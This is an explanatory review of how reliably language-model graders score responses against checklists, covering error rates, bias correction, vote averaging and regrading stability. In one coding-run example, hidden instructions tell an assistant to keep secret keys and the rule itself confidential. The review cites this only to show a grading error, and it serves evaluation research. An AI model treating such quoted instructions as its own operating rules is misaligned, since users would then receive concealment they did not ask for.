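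The researchers also used separate calls to grade AI agents' attempts to order DNA, which experts had scored from 0 to 6. All five graders did worse this way than with one call. GPT-4.1's error, for example, rose from 0.038 to 0.086.

Criteria decomposition was the least successful of the checklist-like methods. A model split a general scoring guide into weighted criteria and smaller sub-criteria, which the grader then scored. This raised the average error of all five graders, both on school essays and on responses to harmful requests. On the essays, the increase ranged from 0.002 for GPT-4.1 (0.134 to 0.136) to 0.044 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error more than doubled, from 0.098 to 0.235.

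The single prompt had an important advantage on the essays because it contained the scoring guide that the experts had used, while decomposition replaced that guide with a model's version. The harmful requests are also a poor fit for partial credit, because the experts were mainly judging whether the response did what the user wanted. Dev and colleagues recommend the single prompt as the default. That is good advice when a tested scoring guide already exists, but the study offers little evidence about tasks where the evaluator has to write the criteria.

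### Scores bunched at the top

A checklist can have roughly the right average score and still fail to separate good responses from better ones. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALSCOPE*, ran into this while building a test of legal reasoning based on Chinese court judgments. A grader, GPT-5.5, scored each answer from 0 to 4 on three qualities: whether it cited relevant law, whether it kept to the facts and instructions, and whether its argument held up. The researchers revised the scoring instructions twice. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 100, the three versions gave these results:

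| Instructions | Share of scores that were 3 or 4 | Grader's average on 200 answers | Lawyer's average on the same answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First checklist | 79.8% | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| Strict version | 40.0% | 56.3 | 75.5 |
| Final version | 70.2% | 71.3 | 75.5 |

The first checklist came closest to the lawyer's average, but Han and colleagues rejected it because fluent answers scored high even when they missed important requirements, and strong models scored close to the maximum. The strict version overcorrected by treating ordinary omissions almost as harshly as failures to answer. The final version gives partial credit but limits the score for serious faults such as arguing for the wrong side.

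Even with the final checklist, the grader's scores for individual answers correlated with those of two lawyers at only 0.31. The correlation rose to 0.70 when the researchers first averaged each model's scores. They don't report these correlations for the first checklist, so it is unclear whether the revisions improved agreement with the lawyers or only spread out the scores.

Bunching at the top depends on how demanding the questions are. The experience above doesn't show that yes rates always bunch there, because the grader gave 0-to-4 scores instead of yes/no verdicts. Cho and colleagues found the opposite with BinEval, whose scores matched the spread of human ratings more closely than earlier model graders' scores did.

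### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how people produced the scores that each study treats as correct. When experts add up points for specific items, as they did for the biology answers, a checklist imitates their method, but a single rating is closer to what they do when they form an overall impression of an essay. A checklist that matches an overall impression poorly may still be a good measure of whether the response met its requirements.

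The benefit of a checklist also depends partly on how strong the grader is. In both CheckEval's experiment and RAND's biology test, graders that did badly with a single score tended to gain the most from separate questions, perhaps because weak graders are worse at applying several criteria at once. But GPT-4o was among the graders that benefited from checklists when comparing pairs, and CheckEval's small models still agreed poorly with each other. Most of these graders are well behind today's best models, which may benefit less from checklists.

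How the verdicts are turned into a score also matters. A yes rate calculated by a program uses every verdict, but an overall judgment that the grader gives after the checklist may not reflect its answers, or may depend mostly on one of them. The yes rate is also a finer scale, since 25 questions allow 26 scores and a five-point rating allows only five, so it can rank responses that ratings leave tied. The finer scale probably doesn't fully explain CheckEval's gains, because averaging three ratings also gives a finer scale but left Mistral Large's correlation on dialogue unchanged at 0.64.

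Noisy human ratings make all of these effects harder to detect. On the easier half of InFoBench, the correlation between the experts' ratings was only about 0.35. If $r$ is the correlation between two raters, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$R = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

and even a perfect grader's expected correlation with that average is only $\sqrt{R}$. With three raters and $r = 0.35$, $R$ is 0.62 and the limit is 0.79. Noise also shrinks the differences between methods. If a checklist raised a grader's correlation with the true quality from 0.50 to 0.60, the measured correlation would rise only from 0.39 to 0.47.

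A study of 250 responses could easily miss a change of that size. This may partly explain why Furuhashi and colleagues found no significant benefit for ratings but some benefit for LLMBar's pairs, where human judges agreed more than 90% of the time. Their null result is therefore weak evidence that checklists don't help with ratings. An evaluator who wants to know which method works better on a particular task should have several people rate each response in a sample, then run the same grader on that sample with both methods.

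## How often is a single verdict wrong, and does averaging repair it?

In recent tests, the best graders get about one verdict in 20 wrong on clearly worded questions about research reports, and about one in ten on long coding tasks. They make more errors when a question is vague or experts disagree about the answer. Averaging many verdicts reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a grader's tendency to answer Yes too often.

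### RuVerBench

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 yes/no questions with human verdicts. Of these, 1,615 are about research reports and 843 about coding runs, which are full records of an AI agent's messages, tool calls and results. The coding runs average about 49,000 tokens, seven times as long as the reports. Two groups of annotators separately answered every question and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.808). The researchers then settled the disagreements.

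This table shows balanced accuracy for six of the 18 graders, with each grader's weakest type of question in brackets:

| Grader | Research reports | Coding runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% (numbers and facts, 93.8%) | 86.5% (planning, 83.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% (facts, 90.3%) | 85.0% (tool use, 81.8%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% (logic, 86.4%) | 89.4% (task outcome, 86.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% (numbers, 85.0%) | 83.0% (tool use, 72.1%) |
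| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% (logic, 82.1%) | 72.3% (tool use, 59.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% (format, 49.7%) | 61.7% (rules, 55.2%) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro graded reports best, and GPT-5.4 graded coding runs best. Llama 3.1 8B was the worst at both and did little better than guessing on reports. The two human groups averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding, so the best graders roughly matched them. However, the final labels came partly from the annotators' own verdicts, which raises the human scores.

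For reports, questions about logic and facts were generally harder for graders than questions about format. For coding runs, the hardest questions were about tool use and rules the agent had to follow. In one case, hidden instructions told an assistant not to reveal secret keys and not to mention this rule. When a user requested a key, the assistant refused but cited the rule. The question was whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions. The grader answered Yes because the assistant had protected the key, but the correct answer was No.

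The two main errors Peng and colleagues found were accepting a response that met only part of a requirement and adding a requirement that wasn't in the question. On coding runs, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On reports, GPT-5.4 was one of the more lenient graders, so a grader that is strict on one task may be lenient on another.

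Asking several questions in one call was also riskier here than on the short chemistry answers and medical replies discussed earlier. With four or five questions per call, every grader tested did worse on coding runs, often by 10 points or more. The changes on reports were small and mixed.

These results probably understate the error rate on an ordinary checklist, because Peng and colleagues removed questions that were ambiguous, subjective or impossible to check.

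### One badly worded question

Rao and Callison-Burch used Autorubric to have Gemini 3 Flash judge chemistry exam answers that teaching assistants had already marked. Given five marked examples, it matched the assistants on 661 of 819 verdicts (80.7%, kappa 0.587), compared with 78.0% without examples. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 others wrong. A much smaller model trained on marked answers had reached 86.8% in an earlier study, so some of Gemini's errors may come from lacking information about how these assistants mark.

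In a separate run that Rao and Callison-Burch break down by question, 663 of the 819 verdicts were correct. Gemini did worst when judging whether a student "partially explains" the relationship between potential energy and ionization energy. It matched the assistants on only 5 of 32 answers, and agreement was worse than chance (kappa = −0.385). Rao and Callison-Burch say it tended to give credit for partial explanations when the assistants didn't.

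The real problem may be the wording. The question about a partial explanation of the relationship is worth about one point, and a separate question about the full explanation is worth about two. The highest score any student received equals the total without the partial point, so the assistants seem to have ticked "partially" only when the explanation was incomplete. A grader could reasonably tick it for a full explanation too, since a full explanation also explains part of the relationship.

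The grader also did badly on a second "partially explains" question, with 14 of 31 verdicts correct. These two questions, out of 27, produced 44 of the run's 156 errors. It would be clearer to ask first whether the answer gives at least a partial explanation, and then whether the explanation is complete.

### When physicians disagree with each other

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversation, came with an early large comparison of a model grader with experts. For the comparison, 186 physicians made 60,896 yes/no judgments on 29,511 cases, with at least two physicians per case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The original grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with a macro F1 of 0.709.

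An F1 score for Yes combines the share of the grader's Yes verdicts that are right with the share of true Yeses it identifies. Macro F1 is the average of this score and the F1 score for No. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that always answers Yes scores below 0.5.

Later results are similar. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma 4 31B scored 0.698 on the full set, while individual physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues. But in the most recent follow-up, *JHealthBench-L* (November 2026), graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 of the English cases, where physicians scored 0.728 against each other. With so few cases, this is weak evidence that graders do worse than physicians.

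The grading prompt also matters. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, took the majority verdict of five recent graders and compared it with the majority of the physicians. The macro F1 was 0.681 with a prompt based on the original criteria and 0.619 with HealthBench's official grading prompt. (These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Han and Kim excluded cases where the physicians were tied.)

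In a preliminary check, they also found a case where Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a correct reason but the wrong verdict. The criterion required the response to ask the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the response did ask such questions and therefore failed, then marked the criterion as met.

When experts disagree, no verdict can match all of them, so some of a grader's measured errors are disagreements between people. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad responses and split on borderline ones. An evaluator should therefore get labels from at least two people and report how often those people agree.

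### What errors do to the average

Two error rates determine how wrong verdicts affect a yes rate. Let $s$ be the share of true Yeses that the grader marks Yes, and $f$ the share of true Noes that it wrongly marks Yes. If the true yes rate is $p$, the expected measured rate $q$ is

$$q = sp + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)p$$

Suppose $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.20$. A model with a true rate of 0.70 scores $0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.725$. A model with a true rate of 0.50 scores 0.575. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the models shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15.

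The errors cancel only at a true rate of 0.80, where false Yeses and false Noes are equally common. Below that the measured rate is too high, and above it the rate is too low. A model with a true rate of 0.90, for example, would score 0.875.

The measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by $s - f$, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy of 89.4% on coding runs gives a factor of about 0.79, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as roughly 8. Llama 3.1 8B's 51.6% on reports gives a factor of 0.03, which would make almost any difference between models undetectable.

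Accuracy alone can hide a high error rate on correct responses. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, describe a checklist that passed only 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. It would be 89% accurate on a test set where 90% of reports were flawed, but 52% accurate on a balanced set. An evaluator should report the error rates on correct and flawed responses separately.

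### Correcting the average with a labelled sample

If the evaluator knows $s$ and $f$, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and shows how to calculate a confidence interval.

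Suppose a grader gives 10,000 verdicts and 72.5% are Yes. People then label a random 200 of them and find 140 true Yeses and 60 true Noes. The grader said Yes to 133 of the 140 and 12 of the 60, so $s$ is 0.95 and $f$ is 0.20. The corrected rate is $(0.725 - 0.20)/0.75 = 0.70$.

If the verdicts are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected rate runs from about 0.716 to 0.734. The large number of verdicts makes it narrow, but it excludes the true rate of 0.70. The interval for the corrected rate is wider, about 0.65 to 0.75, because $s$ and $f$ are estimated from a small sample.

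The 200 human labels alone would give an interval of about 0.64 to 0.76, so the 10,000 machine verdicts add only a little precision in this example. A more accurate grader would add more. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven graders at choosing the better of two chatbot responses. For all seven, the human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the grader's verdicts corrected with those labels. On an easier benchmark, the corrected verdicts gave the more precise estimate.

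The correction is more useful when the evaluator can reuse $s$ and $f$ for new models without collecting more labels. This works even if a new model has a different true rate, as long as $s$ and $f$ stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this when GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers. A sample of 164 labelled pairs gave an $s$ of 0.871 and an $f$ of 0.032. The sample had no pairs of items from two human reviewers, so applying the correction to such pairs required assuming the same $s$ and $f$.

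### When the models have different error rates

A grader's error rates can differ between the models it grades. One model may make obvious mistakes while another makes the same number in fluent, plausible prose. The models may also fail different questions, some of which are harder to judge.

Suppose models A and B both have a true pass rate of 0.60, and the grader correctly accepts 95% of each model's passes ($s = 0.95$). If it wrongly accepts 20% of A's failures and 35% of B's, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.71. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 0.60 for A and 0.68 for B, which widens the false gap from 0.06 to 0.08.

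This happens because correcting both models' scores with the same $s$ and $f$ divides the measured gap by $s - f$. As long as $s$ is larger than $f$, this widens the gap but can't reverse it, so if the wrong model is ahead on the raw scores, it will also be ahead on the corrected ones.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real example. Mistral Large graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. The value of $s - f$ was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. These are the estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's:

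| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True difference | +0.048 | |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++ | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. Separate corrections avoided a confident mistake but produced an interval too wide to be useful.

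PPI++ starts from the average human label for each model. It then adjusts this average using the difference between the grader's yes rate on all the responses and its yes rate on the labelled ones. If the grader is poor, the adjustment is small and the estimate stays close to the human average. In this case, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

Fiedler recommends checking the grader's error rates separately for each model and making weaker claims when $s - f$ is small or differs between models. This requires labels for every model, which removes much of the saving from reusing labels. For a close comparison, it may be simpler to have people judge both models' responses directly.

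### Why more verdicts don't remove a lean

A grader's errors have a random part and a systematic part. The random part varies from verdict to verdict, so averaging more independent verdicts reduces its effect. The systematic part pushes verdicts in one direction, and averaging doesn't remove it. If a grader wrongly accepts 20% of failures, an average over a million verdicts will still count 20% of the failures as passes.

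A majority vote can make a bias worse. Suppose five graders make independent errors. If each wrongly accepts 20% of failures, the majority accepts only about 6%, but if each wrongly accepts 75%, the majority accepts about 90%.

The second case is realistic. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), graders checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high school students. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Letting a minority of graders veto an output worked better than majority voting, but correcting the results with a small set of human labels worked best, reducing the largest error to 1.2%.

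Graders' errors aren't independent either. If the errors of $k$ equally accurate graders have an average correlation of $\rho$, the precision of their average equals that of

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten graders, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth fewer than five. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

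Repeated votes from the same grader usually help less than independent votes would. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations from 0.66 to 0.97 between votes by the same grader, depending on the model. At a correlation of 0.70, ten votes are worth about 1.4 independent ones. On RuVerBench, repeated voting improved accuracy, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. Repetition can only remove the variation between gradings of the same response, not errors the grader makes every time.

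A panel of different models is a better choice, but not a complete solution. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading graders overlapped by 16% on reports and 21% on coding runs. They take this as evidence that most errors come from the particular grader and not from the question. By a rough calculation, however, independent graders with these error rates would overlap by about 4% and 7%, so the graders still share far more errors than chance would produce.

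### Predicting the verdict without reading the response

A lean can also depend on the question. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Qwen2.5-7B grade four models' responses to HealthBench prompts. They then trained a small classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of the questions, without the responses or the conversations that led to them. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88% on questions held back from training.

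This doesn't prove that the grader ignored the responses. Some requirements are harder to meet than others, and the wording can show which. Most models may advise seeing a doctor, for example, while few give the right dose of a rare drug. In the physicians' own HealthBench verdicts, differences between questions explained 15.8% of the variation. Bagaria and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the right verdict shouldn't be predictable from the question at all.

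Their second experiment is better evidence of a problem. For each of 493 questions, another model wrote one response that met the requirement and one that violated it, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. The grader judged both responses correctly in 37.7% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. It gave both responses the same verdict in 44% of pairs and got both wrong in 18%.

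These counts imply that the grader said Yes to 59% of the responses that met the requirement and 40% of those that didn't. The difference between these rates, $s - f$, is about 0.2, so a true gap of 20 points between models would appear as only about 4 points.

Bagaria and colleagues say the grader's limited capacity isn't the cause, but they tested only one grader, and a small one. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, also performed close to chance on RuVerBench's reports, where most larger graders did far better. Stronger graders may respond much more reliably to changes in the response.

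An evaluator can use both experiments to check a grader. In the first check, the evaluator predicts the human verdicts from the questions alone, for example by always giving each question its most common answer. If the grader agrees with people no better than these predictions do, its verdicts show little about the responses. In the second, the evaluator removes or reverses one required element in each of a few good responses and sees whether the relevant verdict changes. For the delay email, the evaluator could delete the apology and ask the grader again whether the email apologises.

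## How much does the score move when the same response is graded again?

The score usually doesn't move much when the same grader judges the same response again. In most repeat studies with recent graders, fewer than one question in ten got a different verdict across three to five gradings. These changes can move a single response's yes rate by several percentage points. Across a hundred prompts, most of this movement averages out, and the choice of prompts then affects the score far more than regrading does.

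### Why verdicts change

The most obvious cause is random sampling. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one. At temperatures above 0 the pick is random, so a grader that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 will answer something else about one time in five. If the grader writes its reason first, the reason is also sampled at random. One grading of the delay email might begin "The wording is polite throughout" and another "The email is polite but abrupt", and each opening makes a different verdict more likely.

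Setting the temperature to 0 removes this random choice, but runs often still differ because the probabilities themselves change slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

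The order of the additions can depend on how busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and that chips order the additions differently for different batch sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which credits researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab, adds that the arithmetic can be repeatable for a given batch. But the evaluator can't control which batch a request lands in.

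These rounding differences are tiny, so they change the chosen token only when the top two candidates are nearly tied, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they have a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A busy server therefore shouldn't change the grader's answer on whether the delay email apologises, but it might change the answer on whether the email is courteous. A near-tie early in the grader's reason can also matter, because one different word can lead to a different argument.

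Comparing the grader's probabilities of "yes" and "no", instead of having it write an answer, can avoid some of this variation. *An Alternative LLM-as-a-Judge Local Pipeline for Better Stability and Batch Scaling* (Ralev, 2026), a blog post from the database company Redis, describes a grader whose labels for identical sentence pairs changed with the batch. After Ralev replaced the grader's JSON reply with this comparison, repeated pairs got the same label. The drawback is that the grader no longer writes a reason before its verdict, a step that improved accuracy in Pan and colleagues' test.

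A provider can also update a model without announcing it. This is harder to notice, since repeated gradings on one afternoon will all use the same version, and more harmful, because an update can push verdicts in the same direction on every prompt. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test of coding agents, recommends fixing the grader's version and comparing only models that the same version graded. If the provider offers no fixed version, the evaluator can keep a set of old responses, regrade them alongside each new model's, and check whether their average score has changed.

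### How to measure the change

The evaluator grades every response $k$ times with the same checklist, grading prompt and grader settings, ideally over several hours or days so that server load varies. Caching must be off, because software such as Autorubric can store the grader's replies, and a stored reply never changes. The evaluator saves every verdict, including each N/A, and reports two numbers.

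The first is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the $k$ verdicts are not unanimous. The second is the standard deviation of the yes rate. If a response's yes rates are $R_1, \dots, R_k$ and their average is $\bar R$, then

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(R_j-\bar R)^2}$$

The flip rate is easy to misread because it rises with the number of gradings. If the grader says Yes to a question with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ independent verdicts are not unanimous is

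$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

If the grader answers yes to a question with probability $p = 0.9$, the chance that repeated gradings don't all agree is 27% with three gradings, 41% with five and 65% with ten, even though the grader is equally unstable in each case. The chance that two gradings differ, $2p(1-p)$, is better for comparing studies because it is 18% however many gradings are run. An evaluator can estimate it as the share of pairs of gradings that disagree. If three gradings split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree. If five split four to one, four of the ten pairs do.

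Repeated gradings with one prompt measure only the noise in generating the grader's answer, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out. The evaluator has to vary the wording of the instructions to learn how much the verdicts depend on it. Rewording can change more verdicts than repetition does. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had graders choose between two responses 50 times per question and found an average flip rate of 14%, but rewording the prompt changed 25% of outcomes. A low flip rate also doesn't mean that the grader's reasons are stable, as Shergadwala's experiment showed.

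### From changing verdicts to a changing score

Let $V_i$ be 1 if the grader answers Yes to question $i$ and 0 if it answers No, and let $p_i$ be the probability of a Yes. The variance of $V_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is zero if the verdict never changes and largest, at 0.25, if it is a coin flip. The yes rate is the average of $m$ verdicts. The variances of independent quantities add up, and dividing a sum by $m$ divides its variance by $m^2$, so

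$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(1-p_i)$$

The delay email has five counted questions. Suppose the grader says Yes to the question about courtesy with probability 0.8 and to the one about what the customer can do next with probability 0.9, and never changes its other three verdicts. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \frac{0.8\times0.2 + 0.9\times0.1}{5^2} = \frac{0.25}{25} = 0.01$$

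and the standard deviation is 0.10. The email scores 0.80 in 72% of gradings, 0.60 in 26% and 0.40 in 2%, for an average of 0.74. The most common score is therefore higher than the average, and someone who graded the email only once would probably overestimate it a little.

Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If 100 prompts each have a standard deviation of 0.10 and their gradings are independent, the standard deviation of the overall average is $0.10/\sqrt{100} = 0.01$. For a single response graded with a weighted checklist, the variance of the score is $\sum w_i^2 p_i(1-p_i)/(\sum w_i)^2$ if the verdicts are independent, where $w_i$ is the weight of question $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability that the grader answers yes. An unstable verdict therefore adds the most variance when its question has a large weight.

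### When verdicts move together or N/A changes

The formula assumes that one verdict's change tells nothing about the others. That is plausible when the grader answers each question in a separate call. When it answers the whole checklist in one call, a halo effect could move several verdicts at once. The full formula adds a covariance for each pair of questions:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \frac{1}{m^2}\left[\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(V_i,V_j)\right]$$

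For the email, the two unstable verdicts are most strongly correlated if the grader answers Yes to the second question whenever it answers Yes to the first. Their covariance is then $0.80 - 0.8\times0.9 = 0.08$, and the score's standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.13.

The effect is much larger on a long checklist. If a checklist has 25 questions, each with a Yes probability of 0.9, the standard deviation of the score is 0.06 when the verdicts are independent and 0.14 when every pair has a correlation of 0.2. Adding more questions would hardly reduce the second figure. An evaluator should therefore calculate the standard deviation from the yes rates of whole gradings, because putting each question's instability into the simple formula could make the score look far steadier than it is.

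Changes to and from N/A also alter the number of counted questions, which the simple formula does not account for. Suppose the email's five counted verdicts never change, but one time in ten the grader answers No instead of N/A to the question about compensation. The score drops from 4/5 to 4/6 in those gradings, so the standard deviation is 0.04, but the simple formula gives 0.

If a response has a yes rate of $R$ on $m$ counted questions, an N/A that becomes a No lowers the score by $R/(m+1)$, and one that becomes a Yes raises it by $(1-R)/(m+1)$. For the email, these changes are 0.13 and 0.03. An unstable N/A can therefore lower a good response's score by more than it can raise it. The flip rate should count N/A as a separate verdict, because a rate based only on Yes and No would leave out these changes.

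### What the repeat studies found

Four studies report a flip rate, meaning how often yes/no verdicts changed when the same response was graded again. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a model explores a software project and writes a checklist for judging proposed changes to its code. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method. SWE Atlas regraded answers to questions about software projects, and *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) regraded financial reports. The last column below converts each flip rate into the chance that two gradings give different verdicts, and shows a range where the split among five verdicts is unknown.

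| Study | Sample | Gradings | Flip rate | Two gradings differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *SWE Atlas* | 510 questions on 30 answers | 5 | 0.8% | 0.3–0.5% |
| *Agentic Rubrics*, questions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 questions | 5 | 2% | 0.8–1.2% |
| Gerek and colleagues | 400 code changes | 5 | 4.8% | 1.9–2.9% |
| *Agentic Rubrics*, questions by Qwen3-32B | 100 questions | 5 | 9% | 3.6–5.4% |
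| Luan and colleagues | 6,625 questions | 3 | 9.0% | 6.0% |

The conversion matters for the last two rows, which both have a flip rate of 9%. The financial verdicts reached that rate in only three gradings, so they were less stable.

The most carefully prepared questions got the most consistent verdicts. Experts wrote the SWE Atlas checklists, and the team removed any question that at least two of three reviewers had marked as invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The grader, Claude Opus 4.5, then answered one question per call. When it graded the same answers again, its verdict changed on only about four of the 510 questions. But an answer must pass every question to pass SWE Atlas, so those four changes could decide whether up to four of the 30 answers passed.

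Luan and colleagues tested unfiltered questions written by language models, and had the grader answer about a hundred in one call. Questions about insight were the least stable, with a flip rate of 10.0%, and those about following instructions were the most stable, at 6.9%. They conclude that such large batches are practical, which is reasonable when the aim is to screen questions. But they didn't repeat the test with one question per call, so we can't tell how much of the instability came from batching and how much from the unfiltered questions.

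The comparison within *Agentic Rubrics* is cleaner because GPT-5 graded both sets of questions. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that stronger models write more stable questions. That is plausible, since a vague question leaves more room for interpretation, but the evidence is thin. One set had two unstable questions and the other had nine. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if the two models that wrote the questions were equally likely to write unstable ones.

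The flip rate can also vary with the grader and the prompt. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of models for language teaching, had several graders each answer the same 76 questions three times. With one version of the grading prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed a verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed two and DeepSeek V3.2 changed four. With a plainer prompt, Sonnet 4.6 changed three. These counts are too small to rank the graders, but a flip rate measured with one grader and prompt may not apply to another.

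Gerek and colleagues give the best evidence of how much whole scores move. GPT-5.4 graded each of 400 code changes five times, answering all its questions in one call each time. The average standard deviation of the score was 0.020. All five scores were identical for 275 of the changes, so the other 125 must have had an average standard deviation of about 0.064. Among changes written by coding agents, those that originally scored at least 0.8 varied less (0.012) than those that scored between 0.4 and 0.6 (0.034). This fits the variance formula if middling work produces more borderline verdicts.

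More reasoning made the scores less stable. When Gerek and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to medium, the flip rate rose from 4.8% to 6.9% and the average standard deviation from 0.020 to 0.030, while the grader wrote about ten times as much text. Longer reasoning may allow more random variation in the outcome. It could still be more accurate, which the test didn't measure. The setting also changed the scores, by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 changes, so an evaluator should keep it fixed throughout a comparison.

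In the same study, Gerek and colleagues had the model write three new checklists from scratch for each of 100 tasks. Scores from different checklists had a standard deviation of 0.081, about four times the 0.020 from regrading with the same checklist. A low flip rate therefore doesn't show whether another reasonable checklist would have given the same score.

Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *MoveBench*, a test of fitness coaching, report far more movement than anyone else. Their criteria carry points and aren't all yes/no. These are each grader's overall scores in three runs:

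| Grader | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.906 | 0.047 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.988 | 0.896 | 0.809 | 0.090 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.969 | 0.859 | 0.756 | 0.107 |

Random grading noise is a poor explanation for these numbers, because the scores fall from run to run for all three graders. If the order were random, that would happen once in 216 times. Something else probably changed between runs, such as the responses, or else the table lists the runs from highest to lowest. Li and colleagues warn against confusing variation in the responses with variation in the grading. The figures are therefore weak evidence about how much graders vary, though they are a good reason to check that the responses stayed the same.

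### More gradings or more prompts?

Grading noise is only one reason why a model's average score might come out differently next time. The evaluator could have chosen other prompts, and the model could have written other responses. Suppose there are $n$ prompts, $r$ responses to each prompt and $k$ gradings of each response. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average score is

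$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar R) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{nr} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{nrk}$$

Here $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance between prompts, $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between responses to the same prompt, and $\sigma_G^2$ the variance between gradings of the same response. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a longer version that includes terms for the wording of the prompt and its interaction with the temperature and the model. An unannounced update to the grader would require its own term, and adding prompts would not shrink it.

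More prompts reduce all three terms, whereas more gradings reduce only the last. For example, suppose the standard deviations are 0.20 between prompts, 0.10 between responses and 0.10 between gradings:

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Gradings per response | Total gradings | Standard error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 0.023 |
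| 100 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 0.011 |

Grading every response five times barely reduces the standard error. Even an unlimited number of gradings would only lower it to 0.022, which the evaluator could also achieve by adding 20 prompts.

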